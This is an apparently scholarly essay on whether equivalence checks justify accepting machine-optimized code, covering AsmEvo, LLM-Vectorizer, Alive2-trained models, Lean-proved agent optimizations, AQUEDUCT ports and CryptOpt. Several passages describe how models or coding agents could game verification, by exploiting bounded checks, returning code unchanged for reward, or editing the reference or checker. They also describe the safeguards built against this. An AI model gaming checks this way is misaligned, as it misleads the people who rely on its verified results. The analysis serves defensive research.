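AsmEvo rejects incorrect candidates before timing them, but it can detect only those that fail on the inputs it runs, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the optimization signal "non-hackable". They do say that the equivalence is empirical rather than formal, and limited to the tested inputs and launch settings. For production kernels with complicated data, AsmEvo records a real call, including the memory it uses, and replays it with each candidate. This test is realistic but covers only the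 shape of the recorded call.

AsmEvo sped up 29 of 30 KernelBench kernels, by a factor of 1.35 on average, and all eight production kernels, by 0.7 to 34 percent. Only 5.1 percent of its candidates became the new best version of a kernel, but the others weren't all wrong. AsmEvo also rejects candidates that don't assemble or don't improve speed enough.

Another language-model system had written the 30 KernelBench kernels. If one kernel was wrong at some shape, a candidate with the same fault would match it.

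### T-LLM and two kinds of error rate

T-LLM, which Fazel, Gamage and colleagues published in 2026, pairs a language-model judge with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. Like Alive2, CBMC copies each loop body up to a fixed number of times and uses a solver to look for an input that causes a failure. Ye and colleagues report that T-LLM has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8 percent, but don't say what total that percentage is based on.

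The figure could be the share of wrong candidates that T-LLM accepts. In that case, if 100 of 1,000 candidates were wrong, T-LLM would accept about 34 of the wrong ones. If it also accepted all 900 correct candidates, fewer than 4 percent of the accepted programs would be wrong. But the figure could also be the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, in which case a user would get a wrong program about one time in three.

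In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues report both rates. Of the accepted kernels, 52 to 67 percent failed their audit. Of the kernels that failed, the six checks accepted between 43 and 81 percent on five of their seven collections. A check can look much better or worse depending on which rate its developers choose, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many wrong candidates the search produces.

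On either reading, T-LLM's check isn't sound. A language model that helps make the final decision can let a wrong program through.

### LLM-Vectorizer: 57 proofs for 149 loops

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite loops in C with vector instructions, which process eight 32-bit numbers at once. They used 149 loops from a standard test suite for vectorizing compilers. Each pass of one of these loops does two things:

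1. Multiply a[i] by c[i].
2. Add a[i+1] × d[i] to b[i].

GCC, Clang and Intel's ICC don't vectorize this loop, because each iteration reads an element that the next one changes. But the correct value of a[i+1] is always the old one. GPT-4's version also reads the old values, because it loads eight elements of a starting at i and eight starting at i+1 before it stores anything. It ran 2.1 times as fast as ICC's code and about 8 times as fast as GCC's.

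GPT-4 had up to 100 attempts at each loop. LLM-Vectorizer first ran the attempts on random inputs, then used Alive2 on loops with a version that passed. If Alive2 couldn't decide, the researchers tried two ways of making its task easier. One unrolled the original loop in the C code beforehand, and the other checked each array position separately:

| Check | Loops | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
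| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling in C | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2 on separate positions | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

In total, Alive2 proved a version correct for 57 loops, which is the 38.2 percent of loops that Taneja and colleagues report. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes that figure as the share of the model's attempts, which would be a different and probably lower number.

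For 61 of the other 92 loops, the tests or Alive2 showed that the code was wrong. The remaining 31 were unproved, because Alive2 ran out of time or memory or had no definition for something in the code. Some of these may be correct, but a safe compiler has to reject them too. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that compilers waste many of the models' optimizations in this way, and proposes dividing the checking between the compiler and the running program.

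The table also shows that random tests can miss many errors. Alive2 reached a verdict on 94 of the loops that passed the tests, and 37 of those (39 percent) were wrong.

In one of these, the original loop reads array c only when the matching element of b isn't positive. GPT-4's version always reads eight elements of c and discards any it doesn't need. If every element of b is positive, a caller could pass a much shorter c, and only the new version would read past its end. In LLVM's language, a read outside an array is undefined behaviour, so Alive2 rejects the loop, even though a caller who always passes full-length arrays might never notice the difference.

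### What the 57 proofs leave out

Taneja and colleagues made three assumptions so that Alive2 could check these loops. Two of them were that the number of passes is a multiple of the number of elements the new loop handles at once, so no elements are left over, and that different arrays don't overlap in memory. Suppose a loop sets a[i] to b[i] + 1, and b starts one position before a in the same block of memory. Each pass of the original loop then adds one to the result of the previous pass, but the vectorized loop reads eight old values at once. Anyone who uses the new code has to guarantee that the arrays don't overlap in this way.

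The third assumption is more serious because Alive2 checked only one pass of each vectorized loop against the matching passes of the original loop, typically eight. Churchill and colleagues' checker uses induction to cover any number of passes, but these proofs don't.

Another loop in the collection multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. A correct vectorized version starts with the eight multipliers 2, 4, ..., 16, then adds 16 to each after every pass. A candidate that omitted this addition would be correct for the first eight elements and wrong from the ninth onwards. Alive2 could accept it with this limit, but a random test on a longer array would reveal the fault, so the tests are still useful after Alive2 has accepted a loop.

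GPT-4's first attempt at this loop used the same multiplier for all eight elements. The random tests exposed the mistake, and GPT-4 corrected it when given the inputs and outputs.

### Training a model to pass Alive2

A check can make a poor optimizer safe, but if nearly every candidate fails, nearly all the code stays unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, with three billion parameters, to write code that passes. The model's task was the same as that of InstCombine, LLVM's pass for peephole optimizations.

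During training, the model writes several candidates for each function and learns from the differences in their rewards. The basic reward is:

reward = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

Here t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves the candidate correct, and m is 1 if the candidate is identical to InstCombine's output. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term, b, measures how similar the candidate's text is to InstCombine's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

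A properly formatted candidate that fails Alive2 scores between 1 and 2. One that passes scores at least 2, and an exact copy of InstCombine's output scores 4. The similarity term helps the model improve early in training, when most candidates fail, but it can't make a failed candidate score higher than one that passed.

If the reward were for equivalence alone, the model could earn it by returning every function unchanged, because every function is equivalent to itself. The bonus for matching InstCombine discourages this, and the last stage of training rewards faster code instead.

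Fang and colleagues also trained the model on Alive2's error messages. At first it learned to write a candidate, predict the error Alive2 would report, and then write a correction. With more training, it learned to avoid its usual mistakes and no longer needed the correction.

The trained model wrote new code that Alive2 could prove correct 90 percent of the time, up from less than 20 percent. The 90 percent figure isn't comparable with LLM-Vectorizer's 38.2 percent, because it is a share of the model's outputs and because peephole optimizations are much easier to check than vectorized loops. When Alive2 finds a fault or runs out of time, the compiler can keep the original code.

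The model's code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine, the handwritten pass. The model produced better code than InstCombine in 20 percent of cases. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports that another model whose output had to pass Alive2 made reliable but conservative optimizations and didn't outperform Wyvern, a conventional optimizer.

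Training on Alive2's verdicts can also teach a model to exploit the limits of Alive2's checks, since code that is wrong only after more loop iterations than Alive2 checks would earn the full reward. This danger is smaller here than it would be for LLM-Vectorizer because peephole optimizations rarely depend on loops. The model also gets no credit for a correct optimization that Alive2 can't prove, so training favors changes that are easy to check.

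### Language models that write the proof

Alive2's solver has to find each proof automatically, and it can time out on wide numbers or long instruction sequences. People can write proofs by hand, but these are often ten times as long as the program. In January 2026, *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of language models in compilers, described rigorously verifying every transformation at scale as a resource-intensive and open problem.

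*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, which uses a language model to complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Trivet supplies a partly finished proof that one piece of LLVM code refines another, and the model fills in the steps specific to the optimization. If Lean finds an error, the model tries again.

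The model can also propose a counterexample, which Lean checks too. Lean won't accept a wrong verdict, because that would require a valid proof of a false statement. The model may fail to establish either verdict, which leaves the optimization undecided.

Ye and colleagues go further in their study from October 2026. Their agent writes the optimized program in Lean as well as the proof, so it can use any algorithm it can express there. It receives a reference function f and has to produce a faster function g, together with a proof that:

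for all x, f(x) = g(x)

The agent in the experiments was OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Its proofs have no limit on the size of the input or the number of steps.

Other projects ask agents to prove that a program meets a written specification. Someone has to write that specification, and an agent can drop any behaviour the specification leaves out. For example, Gulwani and colleagues' formula for clearing a bit allowed any output when the input was zero. Requiring the new program to match an existing one leaves no such gaps, but the new program must also reproduce the old one's mistakes.

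A failed proof is less informative than a counterexample, because the agent can't tell whether its new function is wrong or just needs a different proof. It has to either keep working on the proof or change the code, and it may give up a fast program for a slower one that is easier to prove correct.

### Acceptance in a fresh copy

An agent that could edit the reference could replace it with its own code, and the proof would then be trivial. Ye and colleagues therefore take the agent's new definitions and proof, insert them into a fresh copy of the repository, and apply four checks:

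1. Everything that was already in the repository must be unchanged, byte for byte. The agent can add only its new function, the proof, and any definitions and lemmas they need. The repository must also build when callers use the new function.
2. The proof can use only Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes "sorry", a placeholder that lets people leave a proof unfinished.
3. The function that runs must be the one in the proof. Lean has annotations that tell its compiler to run different code in place of a definition, and the agent may not use them.
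4. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, must check every step. Lean also allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, but the agent may not do this.

The checker also rejects any attempt to redefine equality for the values involved. Lean's compiler and runtime remain part of the trusted base.

An agent can't pass this check by storing the answers to inputs it has seen, so showing it the timing inputs can affect only which inputs run fast. Ye and colleagues still hid them because they wanted to measure general improvements.

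### The longest increasing subsequence

One of the reference functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. This is the most elements one can pick, without reordering them, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, the answer is 3, from either 1, 2, 5 or 1, 2, 4.

The reference program goes through the list and tries both taking and skipping each number, but it can take a number only if it is larger than the last one taken. On an increasing list, each number doubles the work, so 20 numbers lead to about a million combinations.

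The agent's version starts from the end of the list and builds a table. Each entry is the length of the longest increasing subsequence that begins with that number. To compute it, the program finds the largest entry among later numbers that are bigger, and adds one:

| Number | Entries for later, larger numbers | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 1 |
| 5 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 1 for 5, 1 for 4 | 2 |
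| 1 | 2 for 2, 1 for 5, 1 for 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 for 5, 1 for 4 | 2 |

The answer is 3, the largest entry. For 20 numbers, building the table takes 190 comparisons, and finding the largest entry takes one more pass.

The difficulty in proving the two functions equal is that they keep track of different things. The reference remembers the last number it took, while the table has an entry for each position. The agent connected them with a lemma:

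for every list L and every previous number p, query(table(L), p) = helper(L, p)

On the right, helper is the reference's recursive function, which returns the best length obtainable from L after taking p. On the left, query returns the largest table entry for a number greater than p. The lemma also covers the case where there is no previous number and query considers every entry.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For an empty list, both sides are 0. Otherwise, let x be the first number and R the rest of the list, and assume that the lemma is true for R. There are two cases:

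- **The program can take x**, because x is larger than p or there is no previous number. The reference returns the larger of 1 + helper(R, x), for taking x, and helper(R, p), for skipping it. The table's entry for x is 1 + query(table(R), x), and query returns the larger of this entry and query(table(R), p). By the assumption, these pairs are equal.
- **The program can't take x**, because x is no larger than p. The reference skips x and returns helper(R, p). On the table, query ignores the entry for x and returns query(table(R), p), which is equal by the assumption.

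The final theorem uses the lemma only for the whole list with no previous number, but the agent proved it for every p. An induction that covered only the theorem's case would fail when the reference takes a number, because that number becomes p. Proving the lemma for every p makes the induction hypothesis strong enough for both branches.

If query also accepted numbers equal to p, it would give 2 for the list 7, 7, while the reference gives 1. The lemma shows that the proof would then break in the second case, when x equals p.

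The new function processed all the timing inputs in 319 microseconds, almost 4,500 times as fast as the reference, which took 1.42 seconds.

### Many small gains and a few enormous ones

The reference functions came from Verina, a collection of 189 small Lean programs written to be correct rather than fast. The agent found a faster replacement and proved it correct for 156 of them, or 82.5 percent. It may have written correct code for some of the other 33, because a correct function still fails if it isn't faster or the agent can't prove it correct.

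The geometric mean speedup over all 189 functions was 1.851, counting those with no improvement as 1, but the median was only 1.117. Seventy-one functions became more than 1.25 times as fast, and 38 more than twice as fast. The largest speedup, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a long sum with a formula, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces 1 + 2 + … + n. That function alone raised the geometric mean by about 6 percent.

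Some of the smallest gains may be timing error, which the proofs can't rule out because they only show that the functions are equivalent. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed pairs of identical programs and found an average apparent speedup of 1.12, almost the same as their own median speedup. They reduced this error by timing each pair nine times and alternating the order. But they counted any measured gain as an improvement, and gave the agent a second attempt at 54 functions that hadn't improved the first time.

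The larger gains often depended on a mathematical fact that the agent had to prove. One reference program finds the number that makes up more than half of a list by counting every number and then searching the counts. The agent's version stops as soon as one count exceeds half the length of the list, which makes it 3.74 times as fast. This is correct only because two different numbers can't both make up more than half, which the agent proved by showing that their counts can't add up to more than the length.

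### AQUEDUCT: porting real programs to Lean

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a system of agents that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. Three agents each translate the program using a different strategy. AQUEDUCT selects the best translation, or *port*, using differential tests that other agents write. Agents then repair the port as the tests reveal more faults. The port can't call the original program.

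Ye and colleagues used 17 ports for their optimization experiments. The agent chose which functions to improve and produced 92 replacements, all proved equal to the Lean functions they replaced. The replacements had a geometric mean speedup of 1.864.

Many of them removed obviously wasteful work. Cheat, a command-line tool originally written in Go, lets users filter its sheets by tag. The Lean port cleaned up the requested tags again for every sheet. The agent's version cleans them up once and is 5.45 times as fast. It is also twice as fast as the Go original, because the Go program repeats the same work.

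Another function calculates powers of ten. The agent made it return 1 immediately when the exponent is zero, without starting its loop. This is a simple guarded replacement, and the proof covers both the shortcut and the loop.

Whole applications gained much less. Ye and colleagues timed three tasks, or *scenarios*, for each application. Of the 51 scenarios, 47 became faster, and the geometric mean speedup over all 51 was 1.120. A faster function can save only part of the time the application spends in it. For example, if a function takes 23 percent of the running time and becomes 1.864 times as fast, the whole application runs only 1.12 times as fast.

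### The untested and unproved parts

The proofs show that the optimized Lean program matches the Lean port, but the port itself is only tested against the original program. If the port has lost a rarely used option, the optimized version will lack it too. Ye and colleagues evaluated ports of 40 programs on hidden tests that the original programs passed. AQUEDUCT's ports passed 16,345 of 18,642 tests, or 87.68 percent, compared with 68.17 percent for ports written by a single agent.

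AQUEDUCT's own tests can overstate how correct a port is. Its port of the 7zip compression program passed 541 of the 579 tests the agents generated (93 percent), but only 554 of 883 hidden tests (63 percent). When Ye and colleagues planted 190 faults in the original programs, the generated tests caught 101. Some of the other 89 may not have visibly changed the program's output, but a port could contain similar faults and still agree with the original on every generated test.

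The optimized ports are also far slower than the original programs. On average, a scenario took 7.6 times as long in the Lean port as in the original, and the agent's changes reduced this to 6.8 times. The optimized port was faster than the original in three of the 51 scenarios, the same number as before optimization. Someone who already has the C or Go version would have little reason to switch. The results are more useful for programs that people already write in Lean, including much of Lean's own compiler.

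The study also excludes functions that read files, use the network or call code in other languages, because Lean doesn't define their behavior. Ye and colleagues suggest treating such a program as a function that takes responses as input and returns the program's requests and results. An agent could then prove that two versions make the same requests whenever they receive the same responses. Parallel programs would need a different definition of equivalence that covers the orders in which their steps can happen.

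Ye and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the slow Lean port for Rust programs. A tool called Aeneas translates part of the Rust language into Lean functions. An agent could optimize the Rust code directly, translate the original and optimized versions with Aeneas, and prove the translations equal. The faster version would run as ordinary Rust, but the proof would apply to it only if Aeneas translated both versions correctly.

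## Does a passed equivalence check justify accepting machine-written code?

Someone who replaces a program with machine-written code because the code passed an equivalence check is relying on six premises:

1. The reference is right.
2. The relation that the check establishes is the one users need.
3. The check covers every permitted input.
4. The checker and its model of the machine are sound, and the search can't tamper with them.
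5. The code that people run is the code that passed.
6. The new code really is faster.

If the first five premises are true, the new code is correct. The sixth gives people a reason to switch, since a replacement that is no faster only adds risk. A good proof removes most doubts about the inputs and can remove many about the checker. The other premises depend on matters outside the proof, such as who wrote the reference program and what happened to the code afterwards.

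### Errors in the reference

Code that passes an equivalence check has the same mistakes as the reference program. For example, a reference might find the midpoint of two positions in a list by computing (low + high) / 2 with unsigned 8-bit numbers. For 200 and 220, the sum wraps round from 420 to 164, so the function returns 82 instead of 210. The check rejects a candidate that computes low + (high − low) / 2, because it returns 210 for those inputs, but accepts a faster program that returns 82 and matches the reference on all other inputs.

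The problem is worse when the reference is itself new. For example, Ye and colleagues optimized Lean ports made by AQUEDUCT, which had lost some of the original programs' behaviour. For 7zip, the agents still hadn't confirmed 938 behaviours on their own list when their budget ran out. A faster version proved equivalent to such a port has all the same gaps.

Even careful authors can write an incorrect reference program. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt* (2023), quote the cryptographer Thomas Pornin, who wrote that bugs in an implementation of Falcon, a signature scheme, showed that "being super careful" had failed as a method.

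The best reply is that someone who already runs the reference has its errors anyway, and switching to an equivalent program adds none. Any reason to trust the reference also applies to its replacement, so there is strong reason to trust a replacement for a library routine that has been heavily used for ten years, but not one for a GPU kernel that another language model wrote last week.

In some fields people can also prove the reference correct. CryptOpt, an optimizer for cryptographic code, takes its references from Fiat Cryptography, whose code all major web browsers use. Fiat Cryptography generates arithmetic routines from programs its developers proved correct in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Proving the reference correct works well here because the requirement, to multiply two numbers modulo a given prime, takes one line to state, and few programs have requirements that short.

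### Behaviour that the relation leaves out

Two programs can return the same results and still differ in something users depend on, such as whether their running time reveals a secret. A valid refinement can also break a program that relies on undefined behaviour. Souper's developers suspected this when LLVM's tests failed.

The remedy is to add requirements to the equivalence relation. CryptOpt's check requires the new code to produce the right outputs, restore the registers its caller relies on, and leave all other memory unchanged. The check doesn't cover running time. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that their code leaks no secrets through timing, because the reference has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets and the search never adds any.

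A bound on the error would be a better requirement where equality is too strict, as it can be with rounding errors. Ye and colleagues warn that a looser relation, like an incomplete specification, can let the optimizer drop behaviour that callers rely on. They recommend choosing the relation based on what callers can observe.

That is sound advice, but nobody has a full list of the behaviors that callers of a widely used library depend on. For example, a comparison function that counts its own calls depends on the exact order of comparisons. Such unusual dependences are a reason to introduce a replacement gradually and keep the old version available, even after a proof.

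### Conditions on the inputs

An equivalence check covers only the inputs that somebody permitted, and a later change elsewhere in the program can make other inputs possible. For example, *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux*, a change to Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, includes a function that multiplies a 256-bit number by a second number, which must be less than 2^58. The function multiplies a leftover part, which can be as large as the second number, by 38 and keeps only the lower 64 bits. If the second number were 2^59, that product could need more than 64 bits, and the function would then silently return a wrong answer.

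The function doesn't check that its argument is within the limit. A comment beside the limit warns programmers that the argument is "not any uint64" (uint64 is C's name for an unsigned 64-bit number). A proof that assumes the limit would be valid, but it wouldn't cover a future call from a programmer who missed the comment and passed an argument outside the limit.

The same change handles another condition more safely. Its fast code uses instructions that some x86 processors lack, so the library tests for them at run time and runs the older code if they are missing. This is a guarded replacement, and the test takes almost no time compared with the work that follows.

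Limits inside the checker are harder to notice than a stated precondition. LLM-Vectorizer's proofs covered one pass of each new loop, and LPG sometimes accepted a rule for 64-bit numbers after a proof at a smaller width. Someone could call such code formally verified even though the proof left out ordinary inputs. Proofs by induction, such as those in Lean, don't have this gap. People who use bounded checks can partly close it by also testing on longer inputs.

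### Faults in the solver and the machine model

A solver with a bug can approve wrong code, as Z3 did for Souper. Alive2's developers also found six soundness bugs in Z3.

A wrong description of the processor causes the same problem, because even a correct solver can then prove two programs equivalent when they behave differently on the real machine. Minotaur's developers found 11 mistakes in their own definitions of vector instructions.

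Running the accepted code on a real processor takes little effort and can catch wrong programs that the solver accepted, because these tests don't depend on the solver or on anyone's description of the instructions. If their mistakes were unrelated, tests that miss one wrong program in a thousand and a solver that wrongly accepts one in a million would together let through one in a billion, but their mistakes are often related. For example, one of Minotaur's definitions was wrong only when a sum overflowed, and tests with small numbers would have missed the error.

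The search must also be unable to alter the check. STOKE's random edits change only the candidate, so they can't alter Z3. A coding agent that can write files needs a safeguard, such as the fresh copy of the repository that Ye and colleagues use.

### CryptOpt: a checker with its own proof

Kuepper and colleagues found SMT solvers slow on the large numbers used in cryptography, so they instead wrote a smaller checker and proved it correct in Coq. This also addressed the doubts about solvers.

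CryptOpt produces x86 assembly for multiplying and squaring numbers modulo a large prime, which is the slowest part of elliptic-curve cryptography. For Curve25519, a curve that secures many web connections, the prime is 2^255 − 19, and each number fills several registers. The search works as follows:

1. Write a random but correct assembly version of the reference.
2. Make a random change, either moving an operation to another place where its inputs are ready or choosing a different instruction that gives the same result.
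3. Time the old and new versions on the actual processor.
4. Keep the new version unless it is slower, and go back to step 2.

CryptOpt does this from 20 starting points, with 1,000 changes each, then continues the most promising run for another 180,000 changes. Because each change should preserve the program's meaning, CryptOpt can handle functions with hundreds of instructions, whereas STOKE spends much of its search testing wrong programs. When Kuepper and colleagues tried STOKE on the same functions, it mostly timed out or produced code that was wrong or wouldn't assemble. They don't say whether the wrong code had passed STOKE's solver check, so this result isn't evidence against that check.

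CryptOpt's checker runs only on the final program. It goes through the reference and the assembly using symbols instead of numbers, and records every expression in a single list. Suppose the reference computes (a + b) + c and the assembly computes (b + c) + a. The checker turns each into a sum of three terms and sorts the terms, so both get the same entry. Other rules simplify expressions, for example by dropping an added zero, and every rule has a Coq proof. The checker accepts the assembly if its outputs have the same entries as the reference's outputs. It may reject correct code if it lacks the right rule.

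The Coq theorem states that any assembly program the checker accepts behaves like the reference from every suitable starting state. Users therefore don't have to trust the search, the list of expressions or the rules, but they still have to trust Coq, the description of a few dozen x86 instructions, and the step that turns the checker's Coq definition into a runnable program. Checking took between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes per function.

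This is a strong reply to the worry about solver bugs, but only for a narrow kind of program. The checker rejects every jump, so it can't accept a loop or a branch. CryptOpt also tests its checker only lightly, because the search tries to make only correct changes. A search that also produced wrong programs would be a harder test of the unproven parts, especially the description of the instructions.

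Across ten processors, CryptOpt's code was 1.74 times as fast on average as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. The speedup over GCC reached about 2.6 times for some primes, but for two of the largest, CryptOpt's multiplication was 2 to 3 percent slower. CryptOpt's code was about as fast as handwritten assembly. When the researchers put their code into OpenSSL's two assembly versions of Curve25519, one became 1 percent faster and the other 1 percent slower.

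BoringSSL probably uses CryptOpt's output. The change with the 2^58 limit also added assembly for multiplying and squaring in Curve25519, and its description reports 31.2 percent more multiplications of curve points per second. BoringSSL's *Use ADX asm for Curve25519 base-point multiplication* reports 25.5 percent more signatures per second in Ed25519, a signature scheme built on the same arithmetic. Neither description mentions CryptOpt, but BoringSSL keeps this assembly, along with assembly for another curve, P-256, in its folder for Fiat Cryptography, the project where CryptOpt's developers also store their verified files. One of those developers, Andres Erbsen, queued the second change for merging.

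In a 2023 prize entry, Kuepper and colleagues wrote that they were also working to get their code into Bitcoin's cryptographic library, whose maintainers had acknowledged the idea.

### From the checked code to the running code

A proof about one version of a program doesn't automatically apply to the next. Tests of AlphaDev's assembly don't automatically cover LLVM's C++, and Ye and colleagues' proof that the Lean functions are equal doesn't automatically cover the compiled program.

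One reply is to check the code as late as possible. STOKE and CryptOpt compare processor instructions, so nobody has to trust a compiler, only the assembler that turns each instruction into bytes. But code checked at this level is less portable. AlphaDev's routines could run on ARM processors only because they had been rewritten in C++, whereas BoringSSL's assembly can't run on ARM, so the library has to maintain a second version.

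Another reply is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler, and CakeML, an ML compiler, both have such proofs. Lean's compiler has none, although it has many users who would notice common faults.

People can also change verified code by hand. In the C code that accompanies BoringSSL's assembly, three small functions carry the note "edited after generation". The edits let some compilers use special instructions for adding and multiplying. A proof about the generated code doesn't cover these edits, even though they look harmless. It would be safer to rerun the checker on the edited file, if the checker can read it, and to treat any edit it can't check as ordinary handwritten code.

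The same change added tests to check that the assembly functions follow the calling convention, which includes restoring certain registers. CryptOpt's theorem already covers this, but the tests are still worthwhile because they run on the finished library, after any edits.

### Measuring the speedup

Equivalence checks don't measure speed, and a small measured speedup may not be real. Ye and colleagues cite timings of identical programs from PIE, a project on using language models to make programs faster. Across 500 pairs, the apparent speedup averaged 1.12 and reached 1.91 in the top 5 percent.

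A search makes this error worse by picking the best measurement. Suppose 1,000 candidates are exactly as fast as the reference, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The candidate with the best time will appear to take about 16 percent less time than the reference, but this advantage will disappear when somebody times it again.

Fresh measurements of the winner are therefore better evidence than the measurements used to select it. Mankowitz and colleagues used ten machines to time programs during AlphaDev's training and 100 to time the final ones. For lists of up to three numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval was 235,898 to 236,887 cycles for AlphaDev's program and 245,331 to 246,470 for the human benchmark. The intervals are far apart, so the 3.9 percent gain is unlikely to be noise. CryptOpt runs the two versions it compares in a random, interleaved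 order and uses the median time.

The choice of baseline can affect a measured speedup more than noise does. For secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, CryptOpt's multiplication was about 2.6 times as fast as GCC's version of Fiat Cryptography's C code. But Bitcoin's library has its own C code, and a complete operation on the curve took 530,000 cycles with that code and 527,000 with CryptOpt's. The complete operation includes other work that dilutes the gain, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most of the 2.6-fold speedup came from comparing CryptOpt with a slow alternative.

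If the other premises hold, code wrongly judged to be faster is still safe to accept, because users lose a little time but get the right answers.

### Five systems compared

In this table, "Lean study" means the work by Ye and colleagues:

| | STOKE | Souper | AlphaDev | CryptOpt | Lean study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compiler's output, taken as correct | LLVM code, taken as correct | Definition of sorting; 80 examples for VarInt | Proved in Coq | Small Lean functions, or ports with known gaps |
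| Relation | Equal live outputs | Refinement, which can break code with undefined behaviour | Correctly sorted numbers, not records | Equal outputs, with other memory unchanged | Full equality |
| Inputs covered | All, for code without loops | All that satisfy the path conditions | All for fixed sorts; 80 for VarInt | All, for code without branches | All |
| Trusted checker | Z3, instruction formulas, added axioms | Z3 and a model of LLVM code | The test program and a processor | Coq and an instruction model | Lean's kernel |
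| Checked code is what runs | Yes, apart from the assembler | No, LLVM compiles it further | No, engineers rewrote it in C++ | Yes, apart from the assembler | No, Lean compiles it |
| Speed | Large gains on a few routines | Slightly lower overall score on SPEC | Large on short lists, 1 to 2 percent at best on long ones | Large against compilers, about even with experts | 1.12 times for whole applications |

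The case for accepting machine-written code is strongest for CryptOpt, which handles the simplest kind of program. The check on AlphaDev's fixed sorts is equally convincing for the original assembly, but that assembly was rewritten into the code people use, so the check is weaker evidence that the code in use is correct.

### What the cases are precedents for

Programs found by search already run on millions of computers, but Souper and AlphaDev are limited precedents for accepting machine-written code on an equivalence check alone, because people rewrote or reviewed the results before they shipped. Compiler developers wrote Souper's suggestions into LLVM and Microsoft's compiler by hand, and LLVM's reviewers examined a C++ version of AlphaDev's routines.

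These cases can be read as people adopting ideas that a machine found, though they did more than copy them. Microsoft's team turned specific replacements into general rules, and DeepMind's researchers worked out that AlphaDev could safely drop an instruction because two of the values are already in order. From that explanation, a maintainer can tell which later changes would break the code, whereas a passed check shows only that the present version is correct. People had also been cautious with the sorting routines, which, according to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed for more than a decade.

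On the opposite reading, the checks deserve the credit. Rewriting code by hand can introduce errors, so a human step doesn't automatically make the result safer. Microsoft's team seems to have recognized this, since it ran its handwritten rules through Alive before adding them to the compiler. The solver had already verified Souper's test for odd numbers when LLVM's developers turned it down, so they were deciding only whether they wanted the code.

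This second reading fits Souper better than AlphaDev. A solver had verified the rules in Microsoft's compiler as the team wrote them. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests covered the assembly, whereas LLVM accepted the C++ through its normal review.

The assembly in BoringSSL is the closest thing to a precedent for accepting machine-written code because it passed a check. The multiplication file has 155 lines, and parts of it look unlike anything a person would write. At one point the code puts −2 in a register and adds one, only to clear the overflow flag without changing the carry flag. No later instruction uses the result. A reviewer approved the change, but reading 155 lines like this is a poor way to check that they multiply correctly. If the code is CryptOpt's, the proof is a much better reason to accept it than the review.

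Even here, the change's description doesn't show what the reviewer relied on. The library also had its own tests, and Fiat Cryptography had already supplied code to browsers for years, so trust in its developers may have mattered as much as the proof.

None of these cases supports accepting code from a powerful search just because it passed a few tests. The KernelBench kernels and the key-value store that didn't store its values are precedents against doing so.

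### Longer programs and programs without a reference

This argument is not limited to tiny routines, though a sceptic could still object that it applies only where the right answer is obvious. CryptOpt's checker handled all of its functions, which range from 51 to 1,281 instructions, far more than a sorting routine for five numbers. The Lean agents replaced whole algorithms, with proofs for lists of any length.

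A program's structure matters more than its length. CryptOpt's long programs have no branches, and the Lean proofs exclude functions that read files or use a network. To handle larger pieces of a program, Ye and colleagues suggest proving equivalence at the boundary of a module. Each function that other code can call must stay equivalent to its reference, but the functions and data inside the module may change freely. An agent could then replace a list with a hash table throughout the module, which it can't do one function at a time. They haven't tested how well agents can write these longer proofs.

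The lack of a reference program is a more serious obstacle. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest using AlphaDev to design hash functions, which turn data into short codes and should rarely give two items the same code. Two good hash functions return completely different codes for the same item, so equivalence is the wrong test. The search would have to count how often a function gives different sample items the same code, and a function that does well on the samples could do badly on other data.

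Most new software has the same difficulty, because no earlier program does the job. Sometimes a person can write a slow, simple version first and have a machine find a fast equivalent. That is easy for sorting, but for a booking system or a web browser, most of the work is deciding exactly what the simple version should do, and this must be done before an equivalence check can begin.
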